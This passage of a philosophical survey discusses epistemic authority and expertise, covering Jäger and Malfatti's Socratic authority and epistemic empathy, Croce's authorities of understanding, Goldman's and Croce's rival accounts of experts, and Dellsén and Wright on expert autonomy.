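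Jäger and Malfatti don't work through the remaining cases, but examples are easy to find. A man may believe that lottery draws are independent of one another and also that a number is due because it hasn't come up for months. He may never have considered the two beliefs together, and a friend who knows some probability can get him to do so with one question. A student may accept that humans evolved but worry that, if so, there should be no apes left. A biologist can explain that humans and living apes descend from a common ancestor, so she has nothing to revise.

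Explaining authority in terms of equilibrium is awkward because, as Jäger and Malfatti admit, a balanced system of beliefs need not be true, or even probably true. A well-read conspiracy theorist may have beliefs that support one another well, especially if he treats everyone who objects as part of the conspiracy. An authority who wanted only to make these beliefs fit together would have little to improve.

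Elgin replies that a person's views must also be accountable to what other people accept, though not to just anyone's opinions. Someone who thinks that extraterrestrial forces control the stock market, for example, has little to teach others about economics. Jäger and Malfatti therefore recommend consulting authorities, who know more about the subject or handle the evidence better. The ornithologist helped the man because she knew about the new flock, the missing tags and the winters. To improve someone's understanding, an authority usually needs many true beliefs too, and the person who consults her still has to judge whether she has them.

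### Epistemic empathy

Besides knowing a lot, the ornithologist had to work out what the caller was thinking. To do this she used what Jäger and Malfatti call epistemic empathy, the ability to see a question from another person's epistemic position without adopting his view. From what the caller told her, she could gather that he thought the birds had escaped from a zoo because he believed the lake was too cold for wild ones. She didn't share this belief, but she saw that it supported his conclusion. She also saw that he knew about climate change, so she didn't explain it.

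Empathy in this sense has to be accurate. If you grieve for a neighbour whose partner has left, but she is delighted, you are not empathizing with her. A teacher who misunderstands her pupil's reasoning isn't empathizing with the pupil either. An authority may get someone's reasoning only partly right, and sometimes their knowledge or experience differs so much that she can understand little of it.

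Empathy can be local or extended, depending on how many areas of the other person's thinking it covers, and shallow or deep, depending on how much of an area the authority represents correctly. A physics tutor who knows in detail why a student thinks that heavy things fall faster, but nothing about his other views, has deep but local empathy with him. An old friend with a rough idea of all his opinions has extended but shallow empathy. The tutor is enough for someone with a single question about falling objects, but Jäger and Malfatti suggest that, given the choice, people might be wise to consult an authority whose empathy is both deep and extended.

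Jäger and Malfatti find examples in fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes, who often anticipates how Watson will reason and uses this to lead him to the solution. Sometimes Watson remains lost and Holmes has to tell him the answer. Jäger and Malfatti say that Holmes then fails as a source of understanding, although Watson still learns who did it.

They also compare the authority to an experienced farmer who visits a neighbour with a huge system of rice terraces, many of them dry. She can't inspect all of it in one visit, but she has maps and can see which blocked channel would water the most fields if opened. Similarly, a good teacher with only an hour will look for the mistake that causes most of the others.

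Jäger and Malfatti claim that an authority needs epistemic empathy to improve another person's understanding deliberately and reliably, though she may do so without it by luck. Books are a problem for this claim, because they agree that people can improve their views by reading or watching documentaries, and a textbook writer never meets most of her readers. She can still foresee the mistakes beginners usually make, so the claim holds if empathy with a typical reader counts. It is much less plausible if she has to empathize with each reader individually.

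They call epistemic empathy a virtue because it helps to improve what other people know and understand. But a swindler needs the same ability to see what his victim believes and which story will fit those beliefs, and he may leave the victim with views that fit together better than before. Empathy makes an authority better at improving people's understanding only if she also has the facts and wants to help.

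### Objections from Zagzebski and Croce

Zagzebski (2016), in *Replies to Christoph Jäger and Elizabeth Fricker*, defends her view against the cases in Jäger's article. In one case, two authorities disagree, and Jäger argued that a person who lets an authority's belief replace his own reasons has no good way to choose between them. Zagzebski answers that people consult an authority to get the results of an inquiry they can't carry out themselves, as when they hire a financial adviser. Once they have chosen one, she says, they need not worry that another disagrees.

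This is reasonable when the client couldn't follow the advisers' reasons anyway. But once he knows that they disagree, he knows that at least one of them is wrong, and having hired one first doesn't show that the other is mistaken. A Socratic authority could at least tell him what they disagree about. He might then see that they differ only about how soon he will need the money, which he can judge better than either of them.

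According to Croce, Zagzebski also replies that it doesn't matter whether people can actually stop using their own reasons. Her account is about what is rational, and she supports it with the track-record argument. This is a fair reply to a point about psychology, but it doesn't address the worry about understanding.

Zagzebski's answer about the authority who changes her mind concedes more to Jäger. Zagzebski thinks that on medical questions people do well to follow the scientific consensus even as it shifts. In religion and philosophy, they may do better to suspend judgment until they can judge that an authority's belief is likely to survive their own later reflection. So in two of the fields Jäger is most concerned with, she doesn't think people should always adopt the authority's belief straight away. She and Jäger still differ about what people should do in the meantime. The student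 who wonders about free will can avoid a false belief by suspending judgment, but he won't understand the arguments any better. And he can hardly predict which belief will survive his reflection unless he has some idea of how strong the arguments are.

Croce objects that Jäger's account leaves out too many authorities. One group it leaves out is people who simply explain things. For example, a boy rightly believes that fish breathe, but thinks that they come to the surface once a day, at night, when nobody can catch them. His grandmother, who is not a zoologist, gives him a more sensible explanation, and he accepts it. Croce thinks that Jäger must deny that she is an authority, because she lacks Socrates' maieutic ability, the skill of using questions to help people work things out for themselves.

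The definition in the 2015 article doesn't support this charge. It requires that an authority be able to communicate her insights, but she need not do so by asking questions. The ornithologist at Lake Constance explains everything directly, and Jäger and Malfatti present her as a model of how authorities foster understanding. Croce's reading is understandable, though, since Jäger named his authority after Socrates, who is famous for asking questions.

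Croce's other objection is harder to answer. The 2015 article describes every epistemic authority as someone who gets the truth more often than another person and can also foster that person's overall insight. A radiologist who reads X-rays superbly but can't explain anything to her patients would then not be an authority for them. Croce asks why her word that a wrist is broken should count for so much more than a friend's, when the natural explanation is that she is an authority.

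Jäger could reply that the radiologist's word counts for more because she is far more reliable, whether or not we call her an epistemic authority. That would explain why patients should believe her, and it would make part of the dispute about how to use the word "authority". But an account of epistemic authority that excludes the radiologist also excludes a great many of the people laypeople rely on every day.

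Under the wider definition in Jäger's survey, an authority is someone able and prepared to help a person reach his own epistemic goals. This definition answers both objections. A patient who only wants to know whether his wrist is broken can learn that from the radiologist. The boy gets an explanation from his grandmother, whether she asks questions or just tells him.

The drawback is that helping others reason is no longer part of what makes someone an authority. The radiologist who gives one-word answers is as much an authority for a patient who wants no more as a good teacher is for her pupils. What remains of the 2015 view is the claim that people often want to understand, and that in those cases authorities who give them only beliefs fail to give them what they want.

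The wider definition also fits Socrates badly, because it requires the other person to believe that the authority can help him. Euthyphro doesn't think he needs help, and Socrates even offers, ironically, to become his pupil. So by the wider definition Socrates is not an authority for Euthyphro, at least when they start talking, though he is one of Jäger and Malfatti's main examples. He is an authority by their definition, which requires only that the authority really be better placed.

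Croce noticed something similar. In another of his examples, the grandson thinks that boats float because fish hold them up. His grandmother asks him whether fish also hold him up when he lies in the water, and he realizes that the water holds him up. He doesn't have to think that she knows more about boats than he does, because he isn't taking her word for anything. He could have worked out the same answer if his little sister had asked the question.

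This suggests that the condition applies only in some cases. Someone who takes an authority's word needs to believe that she is better placed than he is, since otherwise he would have no good reason to take it. A person who works out his own answers to her questions doesn't need to believe this, though he may have to trust her enough to keep answering.

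## Croce's authorities of belief and authorities of understanding

Croce thinks an authority's job is to respond to the needs of each person who relies on her, and these needs differ. A patient may only want to know what is causing his cough. A cook who wants to make tuna tartare again needs to understand the dish, and he might want the chef to explain it or to let him work it out while she watches. Croce therefore keeps Zagzebski's authorities, who give people true beliefs, and adds authorities who help people understand. In his 2018 article he distinguishes the two kinds by the abilities they use.

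### Two sets of abilities

Expert-oriented abilities, which Croce later called research-oriented, let someone use what she knows to find and tackle new problems in her field. His examples are intellectual curiosity, creativity, open-mindedness, courage, firmness and autonomy. Novice-oriented abilities let someone respond properly to a layperson who depends on her. Croce lists these from easiest to hardest: sensitivity to the layperson's needs, generosity, empathy, sensitivity to his epistemic resources (roughly, what he already knows and can follow), and maieutic ability, the skill of drawing answers out of someone with questions.

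Croce's definitions combine these abilities with conditions about knowledge. An expert has expert-oriented abilities and more accurate information about a field than most people do. An authority of belief is more conscientious in the field than a particular person who considers her an authority, and she uses her sensitivity to his needs. An authority of understanding is also more conscientious than someone who considers her an authority, but she makes extensive use of novice-oriented abilities in general.

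A chef who notices what a cook is asking and tells him not to bake the tuna is an authority of belief for him. If she also finds out what he knows about raw fish and builds her explanation on it, she is an authority of understanding. The two differ in degree, and Croce offers his conditions as cues for telling authorities apart, not as a formula. One person can also fit several definitions, such as a professor who is both an expert and an authority of understanding.

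Professor Ivory Tower is a prominent specialist in quantum mechanics who has no students and doesn't share her data or her progress with colleagues. She is an expert because she knows a great deal about her field and can find and answer new questions in it, but she isn't an authority for laypeople because she has no relationship with any of them. According to Croce, Zagzebski gave no argument for her remark that experts are authorities only in a weak sense if they have no relationship with the people who defer to them. He argues that without a relationship the expert can't find out what someone needs, so she may not provide it.

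The conscientiousness condition causes some trouble. Croce takes the idea from Zagzebski, who means careful use of one's faculties by it. But the sister who identified the red cardinal while her brother was without his glasses need not have been more careful than he was, because she just saw better. It makes more sense to read the condition as requiring that the authority be more likely to get the truth.

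Even on that reading, an authority of understanding need not understand the subject better than the person she helps. A patient, generous friend who gets the facts right more often could meet both conditions without having a better idea of how the facts connect. Croce can't intend this, since he thinks a history teacher is an authority for her student because she has a broader understanding and shares it with him. Croce could add that an authority of understanding must understand the subject better.

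### Trusting someone to improve one's understanding

Croce proposes a thesis about understanding that parallels Zagzebski's first justification thesis about belief. Another person's understanding of a subject has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to gain a better understanding of it by believing what she believes than by trying to work out what to believe myself. A better understanding is broader, deeper, more significant, or some combination of these.

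Croce illustrates the thesis with the history student whose teacher tells him that Iraq's oil was also a reason for the war. (That claim is disputed, but the example works only if she is right.) The student can now see why the war might have looked profitable. In Croce's view, the teacher's authority here comes from the breadth of her understanding, not from having more true beliefs than the student.

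The thesis is about how much the student can gain, which depends on more than how well the other person understands the war. A historian whose lectures nobody can follow may understand it far better than the teacher, but the student will learn more from the teacher. A strength of the thesis is that it explains why people who want to understand something often go to a good teacher instead of the leading specialist.

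But the parallel with Zagzebski's thesis isn't perfect. A patient who believes the radiologist's report that his wrist is broken already has the true belief he came for. A student who believes that oil was a reason for the war, but has no idea what oil had to do with it, hardly understands the war any better. So he has to judge whether he will be able to make the connection himself, as well as whether the teacher is reliable.

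### Replacing one's own understanding

Jäger had argued that preemption gets in the way of understanding. Croce thinks the two are compatible, and that people should sometimes preempt their own understanding. He says that in some circumstances, the fact that an authority understands a subject in a certain way is a reason to accept her understanding, and that this reason replaces one's previous understanding instead of adding to it.

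Croce's main example is a boy whose grandmother corrects his theory that fish come up for air at night. Croce requires only that her explanation fit better than the boy's with other truths, such as those about gills, and with what people have seen of fish, so she doesn't need to know much about how fish breathe. He says her understanding is broader, deeper and more significant than the boy's, so the boy should replace his own with hers.

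In another case, the learner should not do this. A student has worked intensively on why we may believe what other people tell us. Reductionists think we need independent evidence that speakers are reliable, while non-reductionists think we may normally take people at their word. The student's professor understands this dispute too, and she also knows about recent hybrid theories that try to get beyond both positions. Her understanding is broader than his, but his is deeper and more significant because he has studied the two older positions so thoroughly.

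Croce thinks it would be irrational for this student to replace his understanding with hers, because he would then see the links between the hybrid theories and the older positions only as well as she does. He will see stronger links if he connects what she tells him about the hybrid theories with the more detailed picture he already has. She may still be an authority for him, since he will understand the topic better by believing her than by working alone.

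Croce holds that it is rational to replace one's understanding if the authority's understanding is better in at least one of the three dimensions and worse in none. The grandmother's understanding is better than the boy's in all three. The history teacher has a broader understanding that already includes the student's explanation of the war, so he loses nothing by adopting hers. The philosophy professor fails the test because her understanding is less deep and less significant than her student's.

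This rule allows no trade-offs between breadth and depth. Suppose we scored understanding out of ten, and the professor got nine for breadth and six for depth, while the student got four and seven. His one-point lead in depth would be enough to make it irrational for him to replace his understanding with hers. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because he can still add her understanding to his own.

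But if a learner can always add an authority's explanation to his own, it is hard to see when he would need to replace his own. The history student ends up with the same two causes of the war either way. The boy can't add his grandmother's explanation to his own, because they conflict. But on any view of authority, including one on which he weighs her word as strong evidence, he would have to give up the conflicting part of his theory. So the cases show at most that preempting does no harm, not that people need to preempt to understand better.

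### Whether the replacement is possible

Croce also expects the objection that nobody can take over another person's understanding, since part of understanding is grasping connections for oneself. Several philosophers, including Zagzebski, hold that testimony can at best prepare a listener to understand. Croce's answer relies on Kenneth Boyd, who divides understanding into information and grasping, and argues that in easy cases a listener grasps the connections just by making sense of what the speaker says. The boy can get the information from his grandmother's words. He still has to grasp the connections himself, but Croce thinks that in easy cases this takes so little effort that he can do it without weighing any evidence.

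Croce also considers a version of the objection that uses Jäger's account of preemption. Someone who preempts believes something for the reason that the authority believes it. But nobody sees a connection for the reason that somebody else sees it. Croce concedes this but says that preemption applies only to the information. The boy accepts what his grandmother tells him about fish because she says it, and then grasps it himself.

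Given this concession, the boy preemptively adopts a set of beliefs, and Croce already had a thesis about adopting beliefs preemptively. Adopting someone's understanding now means adopting her beliefs on her word and then seeing for oneself how they fit together. Croce could accept this description, but then authorities of understanding don't need a preemption thesis of their own.

The boy's own grasp of the explanation also makes it hard for him to keep believing only on his grandmother's word. Suppose she tells him that fish get their oxygen from the water through their gills. He remembers a fish that died on the deck of a boat with plenty of air around it, which his old theory couldn't explain. The memory gives him a reason of his own to think that she is right. He is no longer preempting if he lets it support his new belief, and otherwise he has to keep a connection he has just grasped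 from affecting what he believes. Croce describes the grandmother as persuading the boy, which suggests that he accepts her explanation partly because it makes sense to him.

In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, Hauswald (2021) criticises weakened versions of preemption as a group, and argues that some of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Croce's version looks vulnerable to this objection, because he thinks a layperson who disagrees with an authority should adopt the authority's view. If the authority turns out to be wrong, Croce says, this casts doubt on whether she is an authority, not on whether it was rational to follow her. But a layperson may have good reason to think an authority is wrong on one point and still regard her as an authority on the subject.

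Hauswald also complains that the versions that can explain such disagreement fail in a different way. Some, for example, don't do justice to how far the justification of one belief depends on many others. Whether or not this applies to Croce's account of belief, it is a natural worry about his account of understanding. A person's understanding of a subject consists largely of connections, including connections with what he knows about other subjects. The philosophy student can't replace his view of reductionism without also changing what he thinks about trust or evidence in general, and his professor may have told him nothing about either.

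### Telling and asking

The grandson's theory is that fish hold boats up. Instead of correcting him, his grandmother asks questions, such as why no fishermen are trying to catch all the fish under a huge yacht, until he sees that the water holds them up.

She has not told him anything about boats, so he has no view of hers to adopt in place of his own. Croce concludes that Socratic authority leaves no room for preemption, because someone who uses only questions to help people improve their own understanding gives them no testimony that could replace it.

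The case of the boy and his grandmother fits awkwardly with Croce's definition of an authority of understanding, which requires that the learner consider the person an authority. As Croce recognizes, someone who answers questions need not see the questioner as an authority. So if the boy doesn't regard his grandmother as an authority on boats, she isn't an authority of understanding for him by this definition, although Croce classes Socratic authorities as authorities of understanding. Croce could avoid the conflict by dropping this requirement for authorities who only ask questions.

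The boy's new understanding is also modest. He knows that water holds boats up, but not why it holds up a steel yacht when a steel spoon sinks. His grandmother could try to lead him to the reason with more questions, but he might do better if she just told him that the yacht is full of air and the spoon isn't.

For Croce, wisdom is the ability to choose well between answering and asking. He thinks an authority who can do both is better than a Socratic authority who always refuses to settle the question, because people sometimes gain more from an answer. His ideal, the supreme epistemic authority, has more accurate information than most people, makes extensive use of both expert-oriented and novice-oriented abilities, and has this wisdom.

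The grandmother is Croce's example of this wisdom, but she isn't a supreme authority on fish, because she knows no more about them than most people do. The boy isn't obviously worse off for this. A marine biologist with the same wisdom could correct more of his mistakes, because she knows more. Her ability to find new problems in marine biology would help him much less, unless he wanted to become a marine biologist.

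### Authors, institutions and strangers

Popowicz (2019) makes the most direct published criticism of Croce's account in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*. He agrees with Croce that authorities can do much more than pass on true beliefs, but thinks the account includes some people who are not authorities and excludes others who are.

Popowicz says that if Croce is right, then Popowicz is surrounded by authorities every time he takes his glasses off. He also imagines emailing his dissertation adviser to ask about the weather in Cologne and learning that it is cold. On Croce's account, the adviser is an authority of belief, just as a meteorologist would be, as long as the adviser is sensitive to what Popowicz needs. Popowicz would reserve the word "authority" for people with the skills to take part in a practice of inquiry, such as meteorology, that the other person can't take part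 in nearly as well, or at all. The grandmother and the sister would then not be authorities.

This objection is partly about words, and a distinction Jäger draws answers much of it. A friend who phones from another part of the world to say that the sun is shining there has authority on that one point because of where she is, whereas a specialist's authority rests on systematic knowledge of a whole field. The adviser and the meteorologist both give Popowicz reason to believe that it is cold in Cologne, but the meteorologist is much more likely to be able to explain why. Popowicz is therefore right that the difference between them matters for understanding.

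Popowicz's complaint about the people Croce leaves out is more serious. Someone may learn string theory from a physicist's books or the evolution of birds from a biologist's documentaries, or may copy a mathematician's methods after watching him work. Popowicz even imagines the mathematician, thinking aloud, criticising a method that the observer has been using. The physicist, the biologist and the mathematician all seem to be authorities for someone they have never heard of. Popowicz adds that even if authorities must be sensitive to people's needs, they needn't know those people personally, since a writer of educational books can know what her readers need without knowing any of them.

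Croce can meet the last point by loosening his notion of a relationship. His final definitions don't mention one, although he says that sensitivity to someone's needs operates only within a relationship. If writing for an audience counts as a relationship, textbook authors can be authorities for their readers. So can scientific bodies, and Croce later extended his account to groups. A health agency that writes leaflets for patients and rewrites the ones they misunderstand is responding to their needs, whereas an academy that publishes only technical reports doesn't do this, though many people believe things because it has endorsed them.

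Relaxing the condition doesn't help with the mathematician, who has no idea that anyone is watching. The same is true of Professor Ivory Tower. Suppose a student overhears her muttering that a famous result rests on a mistake. He has much more reason to doubt the result than if another student had said so. Croce's objection to Jäger about the radiologist then applies to Croce too, since he can't explain the weight of Ivory Tower's remark by saying that she is an authority for the student. He could say that her expertise explains it, but then Jäger could say the same about the radiologist.

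Popowicz also argues that a specialist who ignores someone's wish to understand may still be an authority for that person on other things, such as the facts. This is less of a problem for Croce, because he counts a specialist who answers factual questions but never explains anything as an authority of belief. His account goes wrong only with people who pay no attention to what anyone needs, and it was designed to exclude them.

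Popowicz does give novice-oriented abilities a role. If someone wants to understand a subject and discovers that a specialist will only tell him what to believe, he has reason to stop treating her as an authority for that purpose. On this view, the abilities affect whom people should consult and for what purpose, but someone can be an authority without them.

### Judging who understands better

Croce's thesis about trusting someone's understanding requires judging how well that person understands, which laypeople may find difficult. Someone who wants the truth can often compare track records. For example, a patient can learn how often a radiologist's reports are correct. Understanding is harder to assess, and Croce says little about how a layperson could do it.

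The judgment is easy in the boy's case. He only has to think that he will understand fish better with his grandmother's help than without it, and he can see that she knows more than he does about most things. It is harder when he has to choose between two people who offer to explain something. Croce leaves aside cases in which two authorities disagree.

Croce's rule for replacing one's understanding is even harder to apply, because the layperson needs to know that the authority does no worse in any of the three dimensions. A man who believes that a secret committee controls the weather may have hundreds of closely connected beliefs about it. If false beliefs counted, his understanding might be deeper than a meteorologist's, and by Croce's rule he should not replace it with hers. Croce surely means to count only truths, or mostly truths. But the man can't apply that version of the rule unless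 he already knows which of his beliefs are true.

Illusions of balance, as Jäger and Malfatti call them, make this worse. A person who wrongly thinks that his views fit together may judge an authority's explanation by how well it fits those views, and he may take his feeling of having understood as a sign that the authority understands.

A layperson can sometimes test another person's understanding by asking about new cases. The cook could ask the chef what to change when using beef instead of tuna, and see how the dish turns out. This works well for cooking and engines, where the results come quickly, but badly for the causes of a war, since nobody can replay the war without the oil to check the answer.

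Laypeople can often judge better than the authority whether they know something relevant that she doesn't. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a doctor about one's own illness. What a non-physicist has noticed about everyday objects is almost certainly irrelevant to how quarks behave. But a patient knows how his symptoms feel, and whether he would prefer a shorter life in better health to a longer one in worse health. Even if the doctor understands the disease better in every respect, she may not understand his situation as well as he does until he tells her these things. By Croce's rule, he should not replace his understanding of his situation with hers before then, and he can see this without knowing any medicine.

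## Experts who serve laypeople and experts who serve research

During an epidemic, a patient who has tested positive asks his family doctor when he can safely visit his elderly mother, and the doctor tells him to wait ten days. The doctor has never done an experiment on a virus. She got the figure from the public health agency, which got it from virologists who had measured how long infected people shed the virus. One of those virologists would be very bad at explaining anything to the patient. Philosophers who define experts by their function disagree about which of these people are experts.

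### Two accounts of what experts are for

Alvin Goldman suggested in 2018 that a definition of an expert should start from what she can do for laypeople. He proposed defining an expert in a field as someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems in it that they couldn't solve alone, by passing on her knowledge or skills. David Coady had similarly described the expert's practical role in 2012 as being someone laypeople can go to for accurate answers. The family doctor is a model expert on this service account.

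Croce (2019), in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, defends a research account, on which an expert is someone who can help her field progress by offering true answers to its open questions. He takes the idea from Goldman (2001), who required experts to be able to generate new knowledge. The virologist fits this account easily, but the family doctor probably doesn't at all.

Defenders of either account must also explain what a person needs to serve laypeople or research. Goldman's answer is true beliefs. In 2001 he held that an expert has more true beliefs about her field than most people, fewer false ones, or both. By 2018 he required both. He also set a minimum, because someone can know more than most people and still know very little. This definition mentions neither laypeople nor research, so it is compatible with either account.

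Having few false beliefs is a poor sign of expertise. Croce imagines a herbalist who suspends judgment about everything in conventional medicine. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it may have several, but nobody would ask her about it. Croce therefore agrees with Coady and Oliver Scholz that only true beliefs should count toward expertise.

If experts are defined by how many true beliefs they have, too many people qualify. *What Do Experts Know* gives the example of undergraduates who have taken a chemistry course but are not chemistry experts, and considers raising the threshold to something like the best-informed person in ten thousand.

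Denny, a ski instructor in one of Croce's cases, might meet even that standard. His brother has to take a physiology exam of 100 questions drawn from a published list of 10,000. Denny memorizes all 10,000 answers and sends his brother the ones he needs. He now has more true beliefs about physiology than almost anyone, and he has helped a layperson. But he couldn't answer a question that wasn't on the list, because he doesn't understand how the answers are related. Croce concludes that an expert must understand her field better than most people do. So on his view even an expert who never talks to laypeople needs understanding, though she need not be able to convey it to others.

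### Who is wrongly left out and who is wrongly let in

Croce's main objection to the service account is that it excludes people whom most people would call experts. One is Shyler, a chemist who has made important discoveries but has no social skills and can't help beginners, a case very similar to Professor Ivory Tower. Another is the solitary virologist.

One can reply that the virologist does help the patient, because without her the doctor would have had no figure to give him. The article *Experts* rules out this reply by taking "help" to mean successfully passing on true beliefs or knowledge to laypeople. Goldman's wording is looser, since he allows that an expert may help some "other client", which could include the agency. Croce objects that on this looser reading Shyler would have no specific ability in common with a friend who teaches him a little Portuguese. Counting indirect help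 would also leave little difference between the service account and the research account, since almost any progress in virology will eventually help some layperson.

Croce thinks the service account wrongly counts some people as experts because they can help others with problems they couldn't solve alone. One is Yaos, who has just finished an introductory Portuguese course and can help a friend who doesn't know a word of the language. Another is a grandmother who explains to a boy how fish breathe.

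This half of the objection is weaker. Goldman's definition requires an ability to help "others" with "a variety of problems". If "others" means most people, the grandmother doesn't meet the definition, since most adults know as much about fish as she does. Yaos is harder to exclude, because in a town where nobody speaks Portuguese, one introductory course would put her ahead of nearly everyone.

Goldman and Coady disagree about a similar case. Emma belongs to a closed community that trusts a faith healer, and she has read an introductory medical textbook. Coady thinks that people who are significantly better informed than most of their community are experts, however little they know by outside standards. Goldman requires a minimum level of knowledge, which would exclude Emma. Croce thinks Coady is more consistent, because Emma can do for her neighbours what an expert must be able to do under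 the service account. Anyone who finds it absurd to call her a medical expert therefore has a reason to doubt that account.

Croce also argues that Goldman doesn't require enough of experts for them to help laypeople, which is the role Goldman gives them. A person can understand a field very well and still lack the novice-oriented abilities she needs to help anyone with it. Croce admits that understanding a field isn't enough for doing research in it either, so his own account also requires research-oriented abilities. Coady thinks such abilities are only evidence that someone is an expert, not part of what makes her one.

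The research account also has awkward cases. The family doctor has practised for twenty years and understands disease far better than most people, but she has never added anything to medicine and perhaps never could. Croce can call her an epistemic authority for her patients, but on his account she isn't an expert, and many people will find this as odd as leaving out Shyler. He also discusses Coady's case of a distinguished scholar who keeps her memory after a car accident but can no longer do research or take in new information. On the research account she stops being an expert at the accident, though her students could still learn a great deal from her.

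Croce's condition about understanding works better by itself in most of these cases. The doctor, the virologist and the injured scholar all understand their fields much better than most people do, while Denny and the grandmother don't. Whether Emma and Yaos qualify still depends on whom one compares them with. A definition based on this condition would leave open what experts are for, and perhaps it should, because the doctor and the virologist do different jobs.

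### Quast's practical definition

Christian Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, defends a version of the service idea by asking why people need a concept of expertise at all. He thinks they need it to find someone whose abilities suit their own ends. He therefore treats expertise as essentially a service relation between an expert and her clients. She must be competent enough for what they need, and she has a special responsibility as an expert. A doctor who gives a patient a careless answer has failed in a duty to him, whereas a neighbour who guesses wrong had no such duty.

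In a later paper, Quast argues against identifying expertise either with a person's competence or with the role that others give her. He wants a balanced account that combines her competence, how she uses it, and what she does for others. Croce (2019), in *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints*, answers that these elements are in tension, and prefers an objective account. For example, if the virologist moves to a country where nobody consults virologists, she keeps her competence but loses her clients. If she is no longer an expert, expertise seems to depend too much on other people's habits. If she still is one, it isn't clear what the role contributed to her expertise.

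Quast (2020) argues in *On How Expertise Ascriptions Work* that whether it is true to call someone an expert depends partly on the speaker's situation and partly on the standards of whoever assesses the claim. The family doctor may count as an expert on the virus when her patients are talking about her, but not when virologists are choosing speakers for a conference. This explains why both accounts can seem right, but it doesn't address how the doctor or the virologist should behave.

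### Thinking for oneself and passing on the consensus

Serving laypeople and serving research may call for opposite behaviour. A patient wants the answer most likely to be right, so his doctor should usually give him the view that virologists agree on, even if she would have reached a different one on her own. But if each virologist also just repeated what the others thought, their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

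Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts should form their own views on questions in their field. He calls an expert autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts don't directly influence hers. She can still read their data and be convinced by their arguments, because she then judges the matter for herself. She is less autonomous if she accepts a claim because they accept it.

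One objection, which Zagzebski's argument from self-trust supports, is that ignoring well-informed colleagues is irrational. Dellsén agrees when it comes to forming beliefs, but he distinguishes belief from acceptance, a policy of treating something as given in a particular context. A doctor giving a second opinion sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, though she may privately believe that the first doctor is right. Similarly, a virologist can believe what most of her colleagues believe while telling the agency what she makes of the data herself.

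An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose virologists consider 200 claims about the new virus, half of them true, and each virologist accepts 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones. If two of them judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accept 64 true claims and 4 false ones, so a claim they agree on is true 94% of the time. If the second just copies the first, they will both accept 80 true claims and 20 false ones, so a claim they agree on is true only 80% of the time. The second virologist's agreement then adds no evidence, although she is as reliable as before.

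Dellsén tries to prove the point in general. He measures how far a group's verdicts depend on one another by the ratio

Pr(all accept the claim) ÷ [Pr(first accepts it) × … × Pr(last accepts it)].

A higher ratio means less autonomy. In the example, both virologists accept 68 of the 200 claims when they judge separately, and each accepts half of them, so the ratio is 0.34 ÷ 0.25 = 1.36. For the pair who copy, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. Dellsén then compares groups that are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true, and whose members are individually equally likely to accept it. He shows that, among such groups, agreement in the group with the lower ratio is better evidence for the claim.

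Wright (2024), in *Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts Dellsén's algebra but rejects the condition that a more dependent group agrees no more often on true claims. Such a group agrees more often overall, so the condition implies that all its extra agreement is on false claims. Dellsén has therefore assumed what makes such groups unreliable. Assuming instead that more and less dependent groups agree equally often on false claims would reverse the result.

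Suppose a third pair of virologists talk through the evidence, and each points out things the other has missed. They both accept 76 true claims and 4 false ones. Their ratio is 1.6, higher than that of the pair who judged separately, but a claim they agree on is true 95% of the time. If each was persuaded by the other's arguments, both are still autonomous by Dellsén's definition. So his formula doesn't measure the kind of autonomy he set out to defend.

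Dellsén also offers a weaker condition, which the copying pair satisfy. Copying makes them agree 47% more often overall than the pair who judge separately, but only 25% more often on true claims. Wright thinks this condition just restricts the result to dependent groups that are less reliable. That seems right, because if the individual virologists are equally likely to accept a claim, the weaker condition is equivalent to the conclusion.

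Wright still thinks that experts should judge for themselves, for a less formal reason. People with different training notice different mistakes, and an expert who takes a colleague's word leaves her own training unused. A group that draws on more critical viewpoints is therefore less likely to accept something false. This argument works only if the experts differ. Ten virologists from the same laboratory, trained in the same methods, may all overlook the same flaw even if each thinks independently.

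Dellsén acknowledges that autonomy has drawbacks, such as slower and less frequent agreement. The virologists who judge separately agree on only 64 of the 100 true claims, while the pair who copy agree on 80. An agency that needs advice quickly may prefer more answers, even though it would get five times as many false ones.

Dellsén later described his view as a qualified one, on which autonomy is valuable only for people whom others might consult on the question. Even for these people, the value of giving their own view depends on who is listening. If a virologist is one of twelve people advising the agency, it benefits from hearing what she herself makes of the data. If she is on the radio, many listeners will hear nobody else, and giving them only her own verdict may leave them worse informed than reporting what virologists agree on. She can avoid misleading anyone by making clear whether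 she is giving her own view or the consensus.

### Teachers, writers and advisers

The solitary virologist doesn't go on the radio, so someone else has to tell the patient what she found. Croce thinks researchers would ideally do the teaching, because they are less likely to pass on outdated information and can point learners to the questions worth pursuing. But a good researcher may teach worse than a trained teacher with no gift for research. Croce concludes that experts who can't teach do more for society by continuing their research.

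Researchers need this help too. Dellsén describes an astrophysicist working on cosmic rays who relies on observers for her data, particle physicists for results about high-energy particles, and mathematicians for theorems. She is nearly a layperson in most of the fields she uses, as the virologist may be in statistics.

Family doctors, teachers, science writers and government advisers therefore have a double position. The doctor defers to virologists and is an authority for her patient. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) helps to explain this by distinguishing expertise, which covers a whole field, from authority, which can be narrower. Whether someone has authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is. So the doctor can be an authority on the ten days without being an expert on viruses, and a virologist may lack authority on a question within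 virology if her answer is poorly supported.

How much an intermediary has to understand depends on what her audience needs. Denny would be enough for a patient who only wants the number of days. But suppose the patient adds that his mother is having chemotherapy, or that he could see her in the garden. A doctor who knows why the agency chose ten days can work out whether the reason still applies. She may see that ten days leaves a small risk that his mother shouldn't take. A doctor who had only memorized the agency's leaflet would have to repeat it or guess.

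A clinician should defer to virologists about how long people shed a virus, but not about how to explain it to her patient, because she knows, unlike them, that he didn't follow her last explanation.

### Popowicz on learning a practice

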